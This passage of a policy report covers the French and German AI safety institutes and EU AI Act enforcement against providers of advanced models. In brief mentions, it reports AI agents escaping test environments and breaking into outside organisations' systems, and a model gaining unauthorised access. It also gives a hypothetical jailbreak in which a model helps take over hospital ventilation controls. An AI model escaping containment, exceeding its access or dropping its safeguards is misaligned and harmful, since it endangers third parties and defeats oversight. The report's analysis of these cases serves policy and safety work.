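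INESIA's publishing pace is less impressive. It published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), more than 22 months after its launch. Members had published related material before then, such as ANSSI's risk analysis, but under their own names. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN signed the December report under their own names too. A foreign government or AI company that wants to know INESIA's position has to look in the publications of its members and of the SGDSN.

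INESIA has no published budget or staff figure. Its researchers and engineers come from its four members, so their number can shrink when a member needs them elsewhere. If a wave of cyberattacks hit French hospitals, ANSSI would have good reason to move its experts off model evaluations, perhaps at a time when a new model urgently needed evaluating.

INESIA's funding could also prove unstable. The network has support from France 2030 but no budget line of its own, which leaves it little protection if plans change, as they did in the national AI strategy. The state put €1.1 billion into the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, found that the phase's priorities, budget and timetable shifted considerably as public finances tightened and money moved to generative AI. The court was examining AI policy in general and did not single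 out INESIA.

INESIA's design suits research and developing methods, where a delay of a few weeks does little harm. It is less suited to cases where a developer offers one week of access to a new model. Someone would have to sign the confidentiality agreement, free several engineers and pay for the computing, and the decision could involve four organisations and two departments. INESIA could solve much of this without becoming an agency, for instance with a standing team of 20 people and a contract template already approved by all four members.

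### Powers and access to models

INESIA has no regulatory power, and none of its four members supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

INESIA also does not appear to have tested an unreleased model from a major developer. ANSSI's account of its work mentions no such test and no access agreement with a company. Tests of released models can still reveal a great deal, as the tunnel fans show, but by then attackers may have the same model. Until INESIA gains earlier access, it can offer its German partner tests, tools and experience of running them, but little advance warning about new models.

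## DE-AISI, the German institute

DE-AISI also started as a network of existing public bodies, but with only two members. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) is best known for regulating telephone and electricity networks. Both have enforcement powers, which is awkward because the government wants to keep the institute out of regulation. The government treats the present arrangement as a first phase and plans a larger institute later. By December 2026 it had not decided the larger institute's remit, legal form or location.

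### From Claude Mythos to the June decision

Some Germans wanted such an institute well before Claude Mythos existed. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, the nonprofit Kira called for an independent scientific body to deal with AI-driven threats to national security. Kira specified that the body should not be a regulator.

Anthropic's Mythos model made Germany's lack of an AI safety institute harder to ignore. Anthropic warned that the model could find weaknesses in operating systems and delayed its release. The German government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, the research centre CERTAIN writes in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* So when Germans debated whether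 attackers could use Mythos against their banks, officials in Berlin had little information except Anthropic's statements and British test results. A lobbying letter of 7 May, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), cited those tests to warn that Germany and Europe were paying too little attention to the danger.

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June to create the institute. It was meant to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The government also wanted it to work with similar bodies abroad and push for common international standards, as DPA's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* reported. The next day Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.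 This overstated Germany's progress, since it had only decided to create an institute and the other three countries already had one.

A week later, after the United States had blocked access to Anthropic's models, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said that Germany needed to help shape the technology. Otherwise, he said, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (quoted in DPA's *Minister*, 2026). DE-AISI can do little about that, because it will test models, not build them. A similar block could even leave it able to test only models whose developers have published the weights.

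### The virtual first phase

dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute opened in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call or ceremony. Its motto is that AI must remain controllable, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

The government calls the first phase "virtual" because the institute draws on the existing staff and resources of BSI and BNetzA. The interior ministry and the digital ministry share responsibility for the institute. DE-AISI has no legal form of its own yet, so its evaluators presumably remain employees of BSI or BNetzA, and one of those authorities would have to sign any agreement with a developer. INESIA, which has four members, has the same difficulty.

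The two authorities divide the work between security (BSI) and safety (BNetzA), but the line between them is not very clear. Newswav describes security as protection against cyberattacks and safety as keeping models from becoming dangerous for humanity. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) describes security as protecting AI systems themselves against attack and manipulation, while safety covers unreliable answers, errors and unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that misquotes a tax rule is a safety problem under Euro Security's definition but hardly one under Newswav's.

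Some of the most important tests would also concern both BSI and BNetzA. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment to look for the answers to its task. BSI would want to know how it got out, and BNetzA would want to know why it tried. Running separate tests would be wasteful, but if each agency assumed that the other was running one, the behaviour might go untested.

BSI has more experience. It did most of the government's work on AI security before the institute existed, according to Euro Security. In November 2025, Kühn (2025), an AI specialist at BSI, presented slides describing work with the G7 countries on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of a system's components. A hospital can use such a list to check whether its software contains a model with a known flaw. Kühn also invited foreign partners to cooperate through technical exchanges, joint publications and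 workshops, and perhaps work placements. France and Germany agreed on much the same activities eight months later, so on the security side the agreement may mostly continue what BSI was already offering.

There is less to continue on the safety side. Yet the digital ministry stressed recent AI incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control when it announced the launch, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Under Newswav's definition, this is a safety matter, so it belongs to the network regulator.

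### Staff, budget and results

The government did not announce a budget or the number of posts at the launch, and the two ministries had not answered a press inquiry about them by 1 September. By December, no figures, director's name or evaluation results had become public. The lack of evaluation results is unsurprising for an institute three months old, but the missing budget is a bigger problem because specialists with offers from AI companies are unlikely to wait for it.

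Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. The association wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, roughly what Britain spends. If each employee cost €150,000 a year, a staff of 250 would cost €37.5 million, half of the later annual budget. The rest could pay for computing and for systems secure enough to hold an unreleased model. Pralle and colleagues report that other proposals start at €60 million a year.

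Bitkom proposes releasing the money in stages, and only as the institute hires top people. It wants the government to begin with a technical director of international standing, who would then choose the founding team. The condition protects taxpayers from paying for an expensive institute without experts. But it could also make the director harder to recruit, because a good candidate will ask how much money is certain before accepting.

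### How wide the remit should be

Bitkom wants DE-AISI to study only the most advanced models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. The topics it lists are offensive hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because, it says, other bodies already deal with them. The association would also exclude industrial questions such as competitiveness and the expansion of data centres. It argues that a narrow mission would help the institute resist political pressure and protect its technical reputation.

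According to Wählisch, researchers from DFKI, the AI research centre, want the institute to have a much wider remit that also covers privacy, ethics, human control and the use of AI by employers, the health system, public services and the police. Three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, developed a detailed concept for a German institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken. CERTAIN reports that Baum warned against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation.

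The argument for a broad remit is that most people will encounter AI when they apply for a job or see a doctor, long before a model attacks their bank. An institute that ignored these uses would have little to tell the labour and health ministries. The argument against is that few evaluators can test whether a model could take over a company network, and auditing recruitment software is a different job. A broad remit would also bring the institute closer to BNetzA's regulatory work, since the AI Act has rules for recruitment systems, which BNetzA has a central role in enforcing in Germany.

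This choice also matters to developers because, as Pralle and colleagues point out, a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know what sort of institution it is dealing with. If the remit may later expand to include regulation, a cautious company will hold back from the start. This argument supports a clear remit at least as much as a narrow one.

The government has said that DE-AISI will cover more topics with more capacity in its second phase, but it has so far not said exactly how far the institute will grow. According to Pralle and colleagues, DE-AISI will evaluate the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, strengthen Germany's resilience and pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society. This falls short of the DFKI researchers' programme because it does not mention privacy or employment. It also does not fit easily with Bitkom's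 narrow mission, since an institute that has to look for opportunities in a model may find it harder to tell a minister that the model is too dangerous to use.

Pralle and colleagues argue that DE-AISI should test more than the general-purpose models with systemic risk that the AI Act covers. Their example is the genome language model, which learns from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text, and which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Because such a model is specialised, it may well fall outside the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but DE-AISI could still warn the German government about it. They add that too wide a definition of which models to test would overstretch the institute. Its number of staff is unknown, so this could happen quickly.

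They base their case for having a national institute at all on a similar gap between systemic risk, which concerns the whole EU market, and the security of a single country. If a model were unusually good at attacking software that only German savings banks use, the harm might be too local to count as systemic, but the German government would still want to know about it.

### The case for a government-owned company

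In a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, Pralle and colleagues recommend that the government consider turning DE-AISI into a GmbH, a German limited liability company, wholly owned by the federal government. The task would stay with the state, and only the organisation carrying it out would change. They base the proposal on SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which is also a federally owned GmbH and has a law of its own.

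The main advantage is pay. The ban on preferential treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*) in German budget rules prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND's law lets the company itself decide on exceptions where there are compelling reasons. It can therefore offer higher salaries, and candidates with competing offers do not have to wait for a ministry to approve their contracts. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45% since 2023. A payroll company is not the most neutral source, but few people in the field would dispute that pay has risen.

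A company could also manage its money more freely. SPRIND may carry 30% of its annual federal funding over into later years and move it between approved purposes. With a budget of €75 million, the same rule would let DE-AISI carry over €22.5 million. If a powerful new model appeared in January, the institute could pay for a large test with money left over from the previous year.

A company would also have the legal personality that INESIA lacks, so it could itself hire evaluators and sign confidentiality agreements with developers.

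The gain in independence would be more limited. A GmbH would separate the institute from BSI and BNetzA, but the federal government would own it, appoint its director, and have the power to issue instructions and extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues see this control as an advantage because it keeps the institute democratically accountable. A GmbH would not by itself provide the protections that Wählisch asks for, such as stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The government would have to write those into a law or the company's articles of association.

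The pay and budget rules would not come automatically either, because the Bundestag passed a law to create them at SPRIND. Bitkom, which also favours a GmbH, proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that a later law allow higher pay and eventually give the institute access to classified material. Having to arrange that access is a drawback of leaving the civil service, because an institute that advises on national security but cannot read classified reports would lack relevant information.

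Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get similar freedoms. The government told parliament in July that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure, and Pralle and colleagues described the legal form as still undecided when they revised their report in October.

### Berlin and its rivals

Before the launch, several cities competed for the institute. Pralle and colleagues and Wählisch report these arguments for them:

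| City | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Close to the federal ministries, a large AI industry, easier recruitment |
| Saarbrücken | DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes, branch offices of both BSI and BNetzA |
| Munich | Technology companies and research community |
| Darmstadt | Engineering and cybersecurity expertise |
| Bonn | BSI's headquarters |

Individual members of the Bundestag also campaigned for Dresden. Saarland, a state on the French border whose capital is Saarbrücken, made the most determined bid. Its premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial support that could include paying the institute's rent for a time, and several research institutions signed a letter supporting the bid.

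On 28 August, *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the government had chosen Berlin for the institute, and the government confirmed the choice three days later. The reported reason was closeness to the government's work. Pralle and colleagues find this convincing because the institute will have to brief several ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. Germany gave similar reasons for moving the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service to Berlin from Pullach, near Munich.

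The decision covers only the first phase. Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, and that the state would try again for the second phase. Germany has long spread federal institutions around the country, so the bid has a chance. But people who take a job in Berlin in 2027 may not want to move to Saarbrücken in 2028. The location matters less for the cooperation with France because evaluators can share test software from anywhere, though Saarbrücken would be convenient for visits.

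### Evaluators inside two regulators

A developer that voluntarily lets DE-AISI test an unreleased model reveals valuable secrets, possibly including ways around its own safeguards. It has less reason to do so if a regulator might use what the institute learns. Moving DE-AISI or changing its legal form would not fully remove this difficulty, which comes with the nucleus.

BNetzA has a central role under Germany's law implementing the AI Act. It cannot itself enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, but it can ask the Commission to do so when it needs this for its own supervision of AI systems. Pralle and colleagues think this may worry providers. For example, DE-AISI might find a serious weakness in a model during a confidential test while BNetzA is investigating a recruitment product built on the same model. If the evaluators told their BNetzA colleagues about the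 weakness, BNetzA could ask the Commission to step in, and the provider would face an inquiry that resulted from its own voluntary cooperation.

BSI has enforcement powers in information security and also helps BNetzA. BSI (2026) welcomed the close link between BNetzA's market surveillance and its own technical expertise in a statement on the draft implementing law. This link makes sense for enforcement because BNetzA needs people who understand how attackers manipulate AI systems. But after linking the two authorities' regulatory work, the government used the same authorities to form its non-regulatory institute.

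The government says DE-AISI is not a regulatory authority and will complement the AI Act's enforcement system without duplicating it. BSI has likewise said that the institute will not carry out regulation or market surveillance. Pralle and colleagues call this promising. These statements define DE-AISI's role but leave open what BSI or BNetzA employees may do with information they learn there, which should concern developers' lawyers.

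At least one developer does not seem to be put off by the roles of BSI and BNetzA. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby register entry of 5 August, supports a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad, two months after those roles became public. However, this support commits OpenAI to little, and the entry does not promise access to any model. Bitkom expects access to depend mostly on competence, because developers share models with the British institute partly to benefit from its skill at finding problems. If that is right, DE-AISI must first become good enough to be useful to developers, and even perfect separation from the regulators would not help it otherwise.

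Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI might limit what it shares with BSI and BNetzA to general findings that do not concern a particular developer. The institute could then report that current models can get past a certain type of bank defence, without saying which provider's safeguards had failed or how, and BSI could tell the banks to strengthen that defence. This would protect confidential access and still be useful to the banks. But an enforcement authority can hardly open a case without knowing which developer is involved, so the rule would also remove most of what DE-AISI could contribute to enforcing the Act.

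Wählisch worries about the opposite failure. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand that a company fix a serious problem, when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must get involved, and when the public should be told. He also notes that an institute that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to criticise a provider, and that the provider can advertise that a government tested its model without revealing the results.

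The two positions are easier to reconcile if developers know the rules before a test begins. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and publish the flaw after a fixed period. DE-AISI could agree something similar with developers, keeping ordinary results confidential but passing a defined class of severe findings to the AI Office if the company has not dealt with them in time. Some developers would refuse to be tested on these terms, but others might prefer a known rule to an informal assurance about two regulators. The institute was already in contact with the AI Office when it opened, but Germany had not published any rule of this kind by December 2026.

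## Enforcing the AI Act against providers of advanced models

The AI Act sets conditions for each step the Commission can take against a provider, from asking for documents to removing a model from the market. These conditions largely determine how useful a French or German test result can be to the Commission.

The July 2026 amendment barely changed the AI Act's rules for providers of advanced models. The European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026) amends Article 56 but leaves Articles 51 to 55, which contain most of the providers' duties, as the EU adopted them in 2024. Articles 88 to 94, on the Commission's powers, and Article 101, on fines, are also unchanged. The main changes concern products built on the models.

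### What changed on 2 August 2026

In the first year that the AI Act's duties applied to providers, the AI Office could only ask them to cooperate. Before this changed, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

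According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The procedural rules followed eight days later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules cover the technical means by which a provider must give access, the selection of outside experts, and a provider's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings.

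Providers that placed a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Few of the most advanced models of late 2026 are that old, which limits the effect of this later deadline.

### What providers must do

Article 55 places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Their evaluations must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must consider risks from the model's development, release and use, and protect the hardware it runs on. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

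Providers carry out the evaluations themselves or choose who does. CeSIA objects that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs third-party certification before it can be sold in Europe, while AI developers judge their models against risk thresholds they choose themselves. The comparison is fair for the release of a model, which no public body has to approve. But the Commission can test the model later and disagree with the provider.

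Most providers can show how they meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and the July amendment removed the Commission's option to make it generally valid across the EU. A provider that rejects the code must show in other ways that it meets the duties.

### What the Commission may do

Under Article 88, the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. Even with strong evidence, a German or French authority cannot fine OpenAI for a model that carries too much systemic risk.

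The AI Office will usually start by requesting documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that providers have to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. A request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the provider before sending a request.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board, in which each member state has a representative, but does not need the Board's consent. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, or by other means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on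 its behalf.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with the documentation and copyright rules, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers suitable commitments on systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 93 allows measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An evaluation that INESIA or DE-AISI carries out on its own initiative does not meet this condition, however good it is, because it is not carried out under Article 92. The Commission would have to repeat the test or have appointed experts do so. A national finding can therefore give the Commission a reason to investigate and a method for doing so, but it cannot replace the Commission's own evaluation.

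The prompts, software and logs from a French test would be more useful to the AI Office than the success rate, because the Office could use them to repeat the test in days.

### How large a fine can be

Article 101 still limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × turnover

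The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for providers with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, even though 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

The Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for refusing to supply information, withholding access to the model or ignoring a requested measure. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The provider can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU.

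For any provider with annual worldwide turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover, or about 11 days' worth. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay that and stay in business. Losing the EU market could cost it more. If it made a fifth of its sales there, a 55-day withdrawal would cost it as much turnover as the maximum fine. The power to restrict a model is therefore probably a stronger threat to the biggest providers than the fine, if they believe the Commission would use it.

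### New powers over products

The July amendment greatly strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the Act's term for products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Under the new Article 75, the Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure and those that banks or police forces provide.

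For these systems, the AI Office can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company resists, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day.

None of the articles on model providers contains a comparable right to inspect premises or impose daily penalties. The AI Office can send inspectors to a company's European office if it suspects that a chatbot manipulates its users in a prohibited way, but not if it suspects that the model behind the chatbot could help someone attack a power grid. For that much larger danger, it has to rely on documents, access to the model and the threat of a fine.

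The amendment also lets the AI Office appoint experts, investigation teams and auditors from national authorities to help it supervise these systems, if the authority agrees. Article 92 has no such explicit provision for work on models, in which the two institutes specialise, and provides only for independent experts.

### The work of national authorities

Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems that are outside the AI Office's exclusive remit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division of enforcement for the rules already in force, which cover prohibited practices and transparency. It also notes that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources. The rules on high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems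 that are part of regulated products.

Suppose a company in Hamburg sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an American provider's model. A German authority supervises the software, and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office also supervises the provider's own chatbot, which runs on the same model.

In Germany, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG) designates the authorities under the AI Act. The bill that the cabinet adopted in early 2026 gave BNetzA the central role and made it the single point of contact. It left some areas to specialised bodies. For example, the financial supervisor BaFin would oversee AI in regulated financial services. The bill also planned a coordination and competence centre at BNetzA to advise the other authorities, so that they would not each have to hire their own AI experts.

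France planned to spread the work more widely. Under a scheme the government published in September 2025, the consumer protection directorate DGCCRF coordinates existing regulators. CNIL, the data protection authority, oversees several uses that involve sensitive personal data. ANSSI and PEReN, both members of INESIA, are to provide the regulators with technical expertise. As in Germany, some of the people who test advanced models for the state would therefore work beside those who enforce the Act, but the French technical bodies would not become market surveillance authorities themselves.

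Many member states were late in setting up this system. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight had notified the Commission of their single points of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### The scientific panel

The Act also gives outside scientists a formal way to issue warnings. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities on matters including systemic risks and evaluation methods (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under the European Commission's (2025) rules for the panel, members must be independent of any AI provider.

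Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must identify the provider and give facts and reasons. The Commission does not have to use its powers in response, but it must inform the AI Board before it does.

The scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), which means 31 votes if all 60 members take part. No country can have more than three experts on the panel, so France and Germany together have at most six, who would need to convince at least 25 others. With the backing of a third of its members, or 20, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider under Article 91, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

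The panel met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, models that are hard to monitor, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### How a finding could reach the AI Office

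A finding by INESIA or DE-AISI could reach the AI Office in five main ways:

| Route | Basis in the AI Act | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal exchange | No specific rule for the institutes | DE-AISI in contact with the AI Office; no publicly known transfer of a finding |
| AI Board | Articles 65 and 66; consultation under Article 92 | Regular meetings; no publicly known discussion of a finding by either institute |
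| Scientific panel | Article 90 | Regular meetings; no publicly known alert |
| Appointment as independent experts | Article 92 | No publicly known appointment |
| Request by a national authority | Article 88 | No publicly known request about a model |

Informal exchange is the easiest option and the only one that appears to have been used. Pralle and colleagues write that DE-AISI was reportedly in contact with the AI Office by early August. An evaluator can call a colleague in Brussels the day a test ends. But the AI Office has no duty to answer, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement with the developer may not be able to say much.

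The AI Board would be a suitable place for France and Germany to share a finding with other governments. National ministries speak there, so INESIA or DE-AISI would first have to persuade its own government to raise it. Member states can also give the Board their opinions on alerts from the scientific panel. But the Board meets too rarely for an emergency. It met in November and is next due to meet in March 2027. At the November meeting, member states compared their experience with AI literacy, market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to Uuk's summary, which mentions no test results from national institutes.

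A researcher from Inria or DFKI could sit on the scientific panel, but only in a personal capacity. Members have signed a declaration of confidentiality for their panel work. This declaration does not release them from promises their employer has made to a developer. A finding about a publicly available model would be much easier to bring to the panel than one from a confidential pre-release test.

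Appointment under Article 92 would give national evaluators the most influence, because the Commission could then act on their results. The Act requires appointed experts to have the right skills and to be independent of AI providers, but it does not exclude people who work for a government. INESIA has no legal personality, so the Commission would presumably have to appoint individual evaluators or one of its members, such as LNE. The independence requirement could also be a problem if the model came from EFAI, the laboratory that both governments support.

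Germany is better placed than France to request action from the Commission. Under Article 88, a market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. BNetzA is such an authority and houses part of DE-AISI. INESIA would have to go through a French regulator with a case of its own. In both countries, the request would have to help the authority supervise an AI system, so an alarming evaluation result would probably not be enough unless it applied to a specific product.

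The July amendment added a deadline, but only for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively. If a national authority has good reason to suspect an infringement, the Office must tell it within four months whether it will act. That is a long time when several new models may appear in the same period, but the Office has no such deadline for requests about models.

National authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help through the AI Office. The European Commission provided for this to give them more capacity where they need it for enforcement. BNetzA could therefore get outside expertise on a model without first deciding whether DE-AISI's evaluators may help with one of its cases.

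### A finding followed from test to decision

In a hypothetical case, INESIA uses an ordinary customer account to test a model already on sale in the EU. When the testers word their requests the right way, the model drops its safeguards and helps them take over the ventilation controls in a replica of a hospital. It succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Hospitals in many EU countries use the same controls.

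INESIA sends its prompts and test software to DE-AISI, as the July agreement allows in principle. Because the testers used a public version, they do not need the provider's permission to share the result. DE-AISI repeats the test and gets seven successes in ten. Two teams have now found the same problem, which makes an error in the French set-up less likely. ANSSI and BSI can warn hospitals without waiting for Brussels.

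INESIA informs the provider, which blocks the exact wording but not its many variations. The institutes then send their logs to the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Office demands the provider's safety tests and gives the provider three weeks to supply them. The provider replies that its tests found no such weakness.

The AI Office still cannot demand a new safeguard against the systemic risk, because it has not evaluated the model under Article 92. It consults the AI Board, obtains access through the API and appoints three experts, one of them an engineer from LNE. They reuse the French software but write new prompts, so the provider cannot pass by blocking the old ones. The model succeeds in six of ten attempts.

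This could well raise the serious concern that Article 93 requires. In talks with the AI Office, the provider offers to improve its safeguards within 30 days and pay for a new test. The Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. If the provider refuses, the Commission can demand the improvement or restrict the model. If the provider still does not comply, the Commission can send it preliminary findings, hear its defence and impose a fine.

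Even without a dispute, these steps could take three or four months, and the provider might release a better model in the meantime. The French and German work would save time because the AI Office would know which weakness to look for and its experts would have test software ready. The Office would still have to make the request, hold the consultation and carry out its own evaluation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

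As far as is publicly known, enforcement had not gone beyond information requests by early December. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

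Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how leading laboratories prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not send the request to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

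The questions about outside evaluators could matter to INESIA and DE-AISI. If a provider has to explain to the Commission why it gives independent testers little access, it may find it easier to open its models to a national institute, though the Act does not require it to.

Two incidents over the summer made enforcement more urgent. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. But Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高.

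On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

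Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX had also reported, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

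### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies when a model escapes from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Commission therefore has no authority over the laboratories' testing.

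There is, however, a good argument that the Act covers some activity before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the company later sells the model in the EU, or was already selling it at the time of the test, the Commission can argue that poor containment shows poor risk management. The argument is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the matter.

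This uncertainty gives the national institutes an unusual advantage, because a developer can let INESIA or DE-AISI test an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement whether or not the Commission can demand access. The institute could then warn its government before the Commission's powers clearly apply.

### Staff and pressure to act

The AI Office had 140 employees before August 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Besides laboratory tests, those 40 have to read providers' reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal steps. If ten providers each had an open case, assigning four safety staff to each would occupy all 40.

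The July amendment entitles the Office to "appropriate" resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. It also calls for enough permanent staff with strong technical skills. Around the start of enforcement, the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

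CeSIA and its allies had tried to prevent slow enforcement with their open letter of 9 July. They addressed it to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen and asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia centre whose director signed the letter. CeSIA presented this as a question of sovereignty, arguing that the EU would otherwise fail to enforce its own laws.

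The Commission is not publicly known to have replied to the letter in writing. It sent its first formal requests about six and a half weeks later, which met the demand to start but not the demand to use every power. In November, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain wrote again, this time to the EU's heads of state and government. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

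The November letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about their training compute and evaluation results. INESIA and DE-AISI could help check evaluation results for models they can access. They could do little to check training compute, because providers hold the records and only the Commission can demand them. Uuk reports that Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But the Commission has not published a procedure for receiving their findings.

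## The EU's delayed access to Anthropic's strongest model

In 2026 the EU spent about five months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted the German debate about attacks on banks. It wanted the access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency in Greece, which helps EU institutions and member states protect their networks but has no powers over AI providers.

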